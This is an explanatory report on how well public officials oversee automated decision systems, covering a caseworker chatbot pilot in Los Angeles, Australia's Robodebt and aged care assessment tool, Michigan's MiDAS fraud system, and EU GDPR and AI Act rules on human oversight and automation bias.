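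A summary from Nava's chatbot can be wrong even when the quotation below it is genuine. Gosciak and colleagues tested the chatbot on the 89 questions from their experiment, and it answered 85% correctly. When they removed the answer options, which a caseworker's own question would not have, it answered 76% correctly. In many of the failures, the chatbot focused on minor details and did not answer the question.

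Nava published the evaluation of the pilot. Its lead author, Michael Chen, works for the company and also co-authored the experimental study, so neither study is fully independent of the developer. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week trial with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, asking it an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined over time.

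According to the same summary, the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. This figure comes from the experiment and appears to be a relative gain, since accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from 49%, an increase of about 43%. The experiment used prepared suggestions without citations, so it did not measure how accurate caseworkers were when using the real chatbot with clients.

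Chen and colleagues call the pilot's evidence on workload promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry for the full report, states more firmly that the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules.

### Why caseworkers used it or stopped

Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that caseworkers liked that the chatbot answered within seconds while a client sat in front of them. They used it to fill gaps in their knowledge and to double-check which documents a client needed. It also gave them links and phone numbers to pass on.

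Caseworkers also had practical reasons for not using the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred the official websites. The chatbot did not list local shelters and hotlines, which many clients need. Some caseworkers worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when Nava had last updated each answer.

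Of these reasons, only the worry about old rules clearly reflects distrust, so the decline in use is poor evidence that caseworkers lost confidence in the chatbot. Chen and colleagues found the most active users at sites that took part in training, where managers and coworkers encouraged people to use the chatbot. Sites that dealt with clients quickly also used it more than sites that worked with the same people over a long period.

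Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. Chen and colleagues report that 40% of respondents would recommend it to colleagues, and that its Net Promoter Score was 11. This score is the share of people who give 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the share who give 6 or less, so about 29% must have given a low rating. Nava, describing the chatbot's design, reports a median rating of 8 and calls this "high overall satisfaction". The two figures are compatible, but the median does not reflect the large group who gave low ratings.

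Caseworkers who trusted the chatbot often mentioned its sources. One preferred it to Google, which might return information from 2020, and another liked that "it gives you the source". They also said they trusted it because it confirmed what they already knew, but agreement on familiar questions is little evidence that it is right about the unfamiliar ones they need help with.

Sources can also increase trust without anyone reading them. A caseworker quoted on Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* page was pleased that "I don't have to go outside of the chatbot" to search for answers. The chatbot quotes its sources so that staff can verify an answer, but Nava's published summaries do not include how often staff opened the links. Nava could check its logs, and it could also test caseworkers with a few chatbot summaries that contradict the quoted passages beneath them and count how many people notice.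 Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

### From a nonprofit's advice to an agency's decision

Officials who process SNAP applications have more training in the program's rules than the nonprofit caseworkers, who said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The officials would probably answer more of the questions correctly without help. It is less certain that they would correct more of the chatbot's wrong suggestions, because the caseworkers gave up correct answers even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer on their own.

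The test may have made the suggestions look more useful than they would be at work, because participants did not have to phrase a question or find the relevant sentence in a long reply. But the researchers deliberately chose plausible wrong suggestions, whereas an ordinary chatbot will also make some mistakes that are easier to spot. As in the Dutch survey, participants' answers had no real consequences.

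The caseworkers' answers were also advice, and an agency would still have to decide the claim. If a caseworker wrongly tells a client to deduct his travel costs, the official who handles the application can reject the deduction. But if she wrongly tells him that he cannot deduct them, he may never mention them, and the official will see an application that looks complete.

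## Debt and fraud systems in Australia and Michigan that staff did not stop

Some Australian officials recognised the errors in a debt-recovery scheme called Robodebt, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles often missed the chatbot's wrong answers. The officials told their managers early on, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened.

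### A year's wages spread over 26 fortnights

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), whose Centrelink offices paid these benefits, began piloting Robodebt in April 2015 to recover past overpayments. The system's software compared the earnings people had declared with the yearly totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, DHS told the person to go online and explain. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated their benefit.

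A hypothetical student works for ten fortnights of the year, earning $1,300 in each, and claims no benefit. In the other 16 she has no work, truthfully declares no earnings and receives the benefit. Under simplified rules, claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 for each of the 26 fortnights.

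| | 10 fortnights with work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight, using actual earnings | None, because she claimed nothing | $0 |
| Overpayment per fortnight, using averaged earnings | None, because she claimed nothing | $200 |

The software would calculate a debt of 16 × $200, or $3,200, although she owes nothing, because averaging moves part of her wages into fortnights when she was receiving a benefit. With the 10% penalty that DHS could add automatically, the bill would come to $3,520.

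In practice, DHS often averaged earnings over the employment period the employer had given, according to passages reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the student's employer had given the right dates for her ten fortnights of work, she would have had no false debt. But the dates were not always right, and even when they were, a casual worker's pay could vary a lot from one fortnight to the next. A report for the Royal Commission, summarised on the Austaxpolicy website, found that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

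The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as DHS used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act 1991.

### The checks that DHS removed

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use legal powers to obtain information from the employer. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. Under the new scheme, DHS treated the tax data as its main evidence without confirming it with anyone. The recipient had to disprove the data, sometimes with wage records from five years earlier. DHS expected most cases to be completed online without an officer.

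The promised savings depended on removing the officers. DHS had identified 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. It had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and at that rate its officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. The Royal Commission also thought those reviews had probably already found most of the real overpayments, so a much larger search would mainly reach people who owed little or nothing.

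Compliance officers still handled some cases, but their orders made errors harder to correct. In January 2017, a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system against evidence" that recipients or their employers had already supplied. If the student's payslips had been on file since her original claim, an officer could have seen from them that the debt was false, but would not have been allowed to use them. The worker also described software errors that counted the same income twice, included income that should have been exempt and miscalculated the benefits people had received.

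This account comes from one person, but DHS introduced a manual check around the same time, which the Royal Commission took as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

### Who warned whom

Doubts about the scheme began before its launch. In January 2015, a public servant named Kimber wrote in a draft email that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation", but this wording was later toned down, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, also had legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging. But the version that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included a promise that the way of calculating overpayments would not change.

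DHS's own figures from the pilot then implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The Royal Commission found no sign that the people in charge confronted this.

In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and the help desk for compliance staff. She objected that officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and compared this to committing fraud. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor was one of several public servants who told the Royal Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. The tax office also wrote to DHS in December 2016 with concerns about the department's use of tax data.

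The worker who spoke to the journalist got a faster response. Less than 15 minutes after learning of her claims, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had dictated comments for the journalist, but none addressed the incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed her claims as "incorrect" and did not mention any known problems or the steps DHS was taking to fix them.

Lawyers inside DHS did not stop the scheme either. The Royal Commission found that DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, must have known that a 2017 legal opinion relied on highly questionable reasoning. She did not advise executives about the risk or tell them to get independent advice, because she knew they did not want it.

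When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017, DSS concealed the 2014 legal advice and presented the scheme as lawful. The Ombudsman asked again in 2018 whether it was lawful, and officials replied that averaging used the best available evidence.

Other frontline staff came forward much later, in anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission. They said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal, and they withheld their names because they feared repercussions (Johnson, 2023). The submissions cannot show how many officials distrusted Robodebt at the time, because people who write to an inquiry about a failed scheme are not a representative sample and hindsight may have affected their memories. Taylor's messages are stronger evidence because she wrote them while the scheme was running.

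### Confidence, savings and authority

Some of the people in charge seem to have sincerely but wrongly trusted the method. They reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in the data must mean a large amount of debt, although a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment. Internal legal advisers also seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. This reasoning is circular because it uses the result of averaging to prove the dishonesty that would justify a penalty.

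The Royal Commission put more weight on the pressure to save money. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and their reports to the minister left out the staff's concerns. According to the Northern Daily Leader, the Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS, knew the proposal would mislead ministers but stayed silent. She knew that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, wanted to go ahead, and that the promised savings were impossible without averaging. The Royal Commission also found that Tudge knew the scheme was producing inaccurate debts, so by its findings neither he nor Campbell trusted the system too much.

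Later inquiries judged the same people by different standards. One found that Campbell broke the public service's code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times. According to SBS, it also found that the culture at DHS did not encourage critical discussion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people. It cleared Campbell, Musolino and Morrison of corrupt conduct, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament.

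Trust therefore explains little about why staff did not stop Robodebt. The idea that trust weakens checking does not fit this case, because DHS removed the checks at the outset, before anyone had much experience of the scheme, and some officials who worked on it distrusted it.

They could not protect recipients because they had no authority to act on their distrust. An Allegheny screener who doubted a mandatory flag could at least ask her supervisor to screen the family out. Taylor's doubts could have helped the invented student only if an officer had been allowed to cancel the debt using the payslips on file.

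Giving officers authority over individual files would not have solved most of the problem, because most cases never reached an officer. Someone also needed the power to suspend averaging for everyone, and a reason to use it when reports like Taylor's came in. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, consult frontline staff when designing programmes, and that managers review and respond to their feedback. It also recommended that both departments record their reasons if they decide not to finalise draft legal advice. These measures would make warnings harder to ignore, but would not give the people who raise them the power to stop a programme.

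The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

### Fraud findings without a person in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The software looked for mismatches between the details a claimant gave and those her employer gave. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2015) that it then issued a finding of fraud very quickly and without any human intervention.

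MiDAS could accuse people of fraud over an innocent difference in bookkeeping. The Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She had to report her earnings weekly, so she divided each payment in two. Her employer reported what she had earned each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS classed her as a fraudster. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the end. An official who saw that the two-week totals agreed could have settled the matter with a phone call.

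The Australian and Michigan agencies both took a mismatch between two sets of records as proof that the claimant had done something wrong. Australia produced false debts by averaging people's income. In Martin's case, Michigan treated the claimant's own averaging as fraud.

In August 2015, state officials were still confident in MiDAS, claiming that it was saving money, streamlining the process and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). A rise in fraud findings was poor evidence that the software worked, because false accusations were counted too.

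Government Technology reports that MiDAS made fraud findings on its own from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going back as far as 2007. People faced penalties, and Michigan took money from their wages and tax refunds. The state later dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

### Error rates with and without staff

The state's own review confirms the commonly quoted figure of 93% for wrong fraud findings in Michigan. The agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 findings and decided that 20,965 of those re-examined were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) shows that this first review covered cases the computer had decided on its own. Some of the claimants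 cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake and owed money.

Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other findings. Government Technology describes the error rate for these as "lower — though still significant" but gives no percentage. In August 2017, the agency announced results for a larger set of cases but did not separate out the findings that staff had handled (WKAR, 2017).

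| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| All cases in the August 2017 results | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |
| The remainder, by subtraction | About 40,000 | About 23,000 | About 58% |

The remainder suggests that the agency reversed roughly 40% to 80% of the findings that staff had handled, assuming the August results included all the computer-only cases and all 28,000 staff-handled ones. The range is wide because the results would also include about 12,000 other cases. If the agency reversed all of those, it reversed about 11,000 of the staff-handled findings, or roughly 40%. If it reversed none of them, the share was roughly 80%. The August results covered only people who had not appealed, so some staff-handled cases may be missing and the true share could lie outside this range.

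Findings that staff had handled were therefore wrong less often, but this does not prove that staff involvement reduced the errors, because cases were not assigned at random. Staff may, for instance, have dealt mainly with claimants who had answered the agency's letters, or with cases where the evidence was clearer to begin with. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single click.

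The error rate among these findings also does not show how many of the computer's errors staff caught. Suppose staff received 100 flags, 93 of them wrong, and confirmed the seven correct ones and five of the wrong ones. About 40% of their findings would be wrong, even though they had caught 88 of the 93 errors. If instead only 40 of the 100 flags were wrong and staff confirmed them all, 40% of their findings would still be wrong, but they would have caught no errors. To tell these cases apart, the agency would have to count the flags that staff dismissed, which a list of fraud findings does not include.

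Michigan's fraud accusations were unreliable even when staff were involved, because the error rate in those cases was lower but still significant. The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. Bridge Michigan later reported that staff had to review every fraud accusation, but it also quoted a lawyer who still heard every day from people with similar problems.

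### Aged care assessors who cannot change the result

On 1 November 2025, Australia began using another system that staff cannot overrule, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much support older people receive at home. A trained assessor interviews the person about her health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns her to a funding level and another sets her priority in the queue. The health department says the software is not artificial intelligence and only applies published rules, according to HelloCare (2025).

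According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, aged care support has eight levels, ranging from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, and placing someone one level too low can cost them between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

The assessor cannot change the level or the priority, even if she believes the result is clinically wrong. She can still draw up the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits of that result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explain that an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the funding level but must use the method the rules prescribe. The delegate has no discretion over the result, although the arrangement formally resembles decision support.

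Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, but the government had apparently already decided to remove that override. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the decision dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government presented in May 2024.

There is a reasonable case for a fixed result, because thousands of people apply, assessors can disagree about the same person, and it seems unfair if the amount someone receives depends on who visits her. Professional judgment can also be worse than a simple model, as Swedish employment caseworkers' poor predictions show. But consistency is a benefit only if the algorithm is fairly accurate, and there is no public evidence that the government tested whether the funding levels predict the care people need. The algorithm's designers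 relied on experts' estimates instead. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it was turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

Complaints grew quickly, and about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April 2026. The department blamed human assessors when the tool produced an inappropriate result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors may be at fault in some cases, since they can misunderstand an answer or enter it wrongly. But blaming them puts them in a similar position to the officials in Estonia who expected to be blamed for the software's mistakes, except that the assessors cannot correct the result.

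### What Australia decided in 2026

In June 2026, the opposition introduced a bill to restore the override. The department instead let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes this as a workaround. It helps when an assessor has made an entry error. If her entries are accurate but the result is wrong, she can change it this way only by entering something less accurate, as some Polish employment officers did. Anyone who later used those records to test the algorithm would get misleading results. Assessors could also refer a result they thought was wrong to the department.

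The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He doubted that the referral procedure was enough and wanted the law to let assessors override the algorithm. He also said the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The department had also failed to implement the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

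A Senate committee made the same recommendation in November and called for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. When the Ombudsman reported, the government had not agreed to an override, but it had promised to hold an independent review of the assessments in the first half of 2027 and to set up a separate procedure for exceptional cases. That procedure is expected to start in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

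The referral procedure gives assessors a way to have their doubts considered, which Taylor did not have when messaging the help desk. But the department still decides whether to act on those doubts, and the older person may have to manage with too little help while waiting. Giving assessors a right to override would be quicker, but it could lead to people with similar needs being treated differently.

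Nobody yet knows how often assessors would improve the results. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* points out that the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. The independent review could find out by asking assessors to record the level they would choose before they see the tool's result. Clinicians who had seen neither answer could then assess a random sample of the same people. This would show how often the tool is wrong, and whether assessors are right when they disagree with it.

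## European rules on human oversight and the evidence against relying on them

Australia's Ombudsman wanted a law that would let aged care assessors override an algorithm. The European Union adopted a similar rule in its AI Act in 2024, but the rule does not yet apply to benefit systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Its restriction depends on whether a human really took part in the decision, while the AI Act also sets out what that person must be able to do. Neither law expressly requires an agency to find out how many of the system's errors that person catches.

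### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a housing allowance would meet that condition. For benefits, the most important exception lets a country authorise such decisions by law, as long as the law also protects the people concerned.

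The word "solely" seemed to offer agencies a way around the article, because an official who clicked "confirm" had formally made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked how SCHUFA had scored her, but it gave her only a general outline and argued that lenders made the decisions.

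The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied partly on a finding by the German court that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The other reason was a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant that information, and the bank could hardly have explained a score that another company had calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

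Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the SCHUFA judgment broadly, as covering cases where the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. The categories in Polish job centres would probably have met this test, since officers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of them in the early figures. The same argument would be harder to make about Allegheny's mandatory flags, because supervisors screened out at least a fifth of the flagged children. However, SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and a court might treat an agency and its own officials differently.

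The test depends on how often people follow a score, which is a poor guide to how well they check it. An agency could make its decisions look more human by getting officials to override more outputs, even correct ones. But the judgment gives override records new legal significance, because an agency that says its officials make the decisions may have to show that they sometimes override the software.

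### Which benefit systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I*, these include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The European Commission's web page *Essential Services* gives examples that show how widely the high-risk category can reach. A system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is one that flags applications for possible fraud, even if a human then investigates, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch benefits department's risk model would have fallen into this group. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk, but one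 that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is not.

The Commission also exempts software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, on the grounds that the software has a narrow task and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Sweden's SAMU, which highlights passages in medical certificates, might qualify for the same reason. But the Commission assumes that case handlers will read the full reports, and they may not do so when they have summaries.

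Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar objection to the exemptions in general, arguing that automation bias can turn a system meant only to support a decision into one that effectively makes it. The provider, the organisation that develops the system, decides before launch whether an exemption applies, and no authority reviews that decision in advance. However, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *High risk AI systems*. Providers must also register the systems they consider exempt in an EU database, according to the law firm Freshfields.

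The Act has a larger gap for benefit administration, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover the program that grants Estonian family allowances or the one that processes claims in Trelleborg. It might not cover a European Robodebt either, since dividing a year's wages by 26 is a fixed rule. Australia's health department says its aged care tool also applies fixed rules. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

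### What the provider and the agency must do

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the "deployer", which here means the agency that uses the system. An agency that develops its own software can be both.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the system to enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The rule that two people must separately confirm a result applies only to certain biometric identification systems, so one official is enough to confirm a result in a benefits case.

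The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

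These rules address several weaknesses in the earlier cases. Swedish caseworkers need a working group's help to reverse a negative recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's power to override a system's output in any particular situation. The duty to suspend a system would have given Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt more force, had that software counted as AI. But the Act sets no minimum time for reading a file and no limit on caseloads. A Polish officer with hundreds of clients and a duty to justify every override could therefore have had all the formal powers the Act requires, though it is debatable whether she would have had the "necessary support".

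### A start date in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, as of 20 November 2026, the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

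Systems already in use before the new date of December 2027 generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and the original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for them. An agency could therefore keep using an unchanged tool for some time after December 2027 before the oversight duties applied to it.

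The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 separately requires that overseers have the necessary training. A further package on data and cybersecurity law, which could change the GDPR, was still under negotiation, and Freshfields expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

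### Can a regulator enforce awareness of a bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The two main problems they see are that the duty falls largely on the wrong organisation and that a breach would be hard to prove.

The provider controls the screen layout and the instructions. But psychological research also attributes automation bias to workload, tiredness, training, social environment and accountability for decisions, and the agency controls most of these. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the agency's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers should include making them aware of the bias. Their argument is plausible, but the requirement isn't explicit in Article 26, and an agency could contest it.

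Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a provider that reads the duty narrowly and only prints a warning in the manual has not done enough if the warning changes nothing. On that view, evidence that automation bias occurred could be evidence of a breach.

Proving this would be difficult, partly because awareness is a state of mind, though courts do infer states of mind such as criminal intent. The greater obstacle is that a legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, and a single mistake shows very little. Suppose careful officials miss one error in five. An official who missed one error could easily be careful, but a careful official would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing eight out of ten independent errors. Even an official who missed eight might be bad at the work rather than subject to automation bias. Showing automation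 bias would require evidence that she did better on similar files without the system's advice, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did on easy questions.

Re-enacting an agency's work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what officials had been told about the bias and check the logs for signs of inattention. If an official confirmed a refusal after four seconds, she cannot have read the payslips. Forty quick confirmations of straightforward claims would be much weaker evidence of inattention, because those claims may have needed little attention.

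It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring in which ten women and ten men apply and the system selects three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on numerical thresholds. If she accepts the result, it is hard to tell whether she was biased towards the system or made a defensible judgment. This is a bigger problem for decisions about which jobseekers should get help than for the cleaner's claim, where the correct wage is a matter of fact.

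If the duty were enforced strictly, a provider that feared blame for automation bias might design its system to make officials reject more outputs, including correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias reflects a choice to tolerate human error more readily than a transfer of power to machines. But when an official overrides a correct grant, the claimant loses money just as she would if the machine had made the mistake.

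They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with it. They call experimental testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes the same range of options, from simple checklists to resource-intensive tests of whether oversight works. A checklist would be cheaper and can confirm that an override button exists, but it can't show whether officials press it in the right cases.

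### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind wrongly assume that people can protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. According to Green, the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He finds the assumption in three types of policy: those that forbid decisions made solely by a machine, those that require that officials be able to depart from its advice, and those that require human involvement to be "meaningful", for example by demanding training or explanations.

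His other objection is that policymakers who make this assumption anyway feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have questioned, because they expect a human to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the frontline official looks responsible, and the vendor and the managers who chose the system face less scrutiny. Something similar happened in Australia, where the health department blamed assessors for inappropriate results they had no power to change.

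Green would instead make institutions responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Poland's ministry would have struggled at the first stage, since it had not statistically analysed jobseekers' needs or their chances of finding work.

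The proposal has practical difficulties. People who are new to the system may check more carefully in a test before launch than they will after two years of good results, so an agency would have to repeat the test. A small municipality like Trelleborg could hardly run its own experiments. Municipalities that use the same software could share the cost, but the results would apply to all of them only if their staff worked under similar conditions.

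### Evidence that oversight can work

The strongest evidence against Green's claim about people's abilities comes from Allegheny County, where a software fault made some families' risk scores too low and staff still screened in many of those families. In the randomised trial in Colorado, children also seem to have come to less harm when teams could see a score and were free to disagree with it.

These results count against any general claim that officials cannot oversee algorithms, but they fit less well with a policy that simply assigns a human to oversee every system. The child protection staff had independent information to check a score against, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers, who missed most of the chatbot's errors, could check its answers only against their memory.

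Green could accept all this, since he asks agencies for evidence and Allegheny now has some. His critics could reply that he is too pessimistic about what agencies would find if they looked. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to put it on the agency, given the poor results elsewhere, particularly when the system can take away someone's income.

### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory system

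The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers distinguish between AI systems that discriminate and those that do not. In the experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

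The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic system. When they used the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected those choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override the system.

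This is a serious problem for Article 14, which is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as prevent technical errors. The participants had relevant professional experience, but changing the system evidently did more for fairness than having them supervise it. However, they were not public officials, and a private company's priorities may differ from a benefits agency's.

Part of the explanation may be that discrimination is often invisible in a single case. In the hiring example, an overseer who sees one rejected woman can usually find a plausible reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares selection rates. Similarly, Allegheny's screeners coped with individual faulty scores but did not discover the software fault behind them. Allegheny staff did narrow the racial gap in the tool's recommendations, so people can sometimes offset a pattern without seeing the totals, but an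 agency should still have someone check them.

### Remedies for weak scrutiny

The remedies that agencies and researchers propose most often are not necessarily the most tested. The table compares the evidence for six of them in the cases described so far.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested on officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Douglas County workers misunderstood the tool after three hours of it | Not in a controlled comparison |
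| Explanations | No clear effect on officers' trust in one experiment, more trust but no better decisions in another | Yes, on serving and retired police officers |
| Recording one's own judgment first | Douglas County teams discussed cases before seeing the score and rarely changed their minds | In use, but nobody isolated its effect |
| Planted errors | Los Angeles caseworkers corrected 18.5% of wrong suggestions | No, on nonprofit caseworkers |
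| Independent audits of samples | Reviews in Michigan and the Netherlands exposed problems in past decisions | Used on agencies' decisions, but not tested as a way to improve checking |
| Published catch rates | None | No |

Training is the remedy closest to the AI Act's idea of awareness, but there is little reason to expect a general warning to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the psychological research concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The results for the West Point cadets suggested that training that only makes people suspicious could also lead them to reject good advice. Teaching officials where a particular system fails, such as on claims from the self-employed, would probably help more.

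Explanations are the measure tested most directly on public employees, and the results have been disappointing. But the experiments covered police work, and explanations might help more when an official needs to know which wage record the software used. An agency could test this by giving officials files with known errors, half with an explanation and half without, and counting the errors they catch. Asking officials whether they like the explanations would not show whether they catch more errors.

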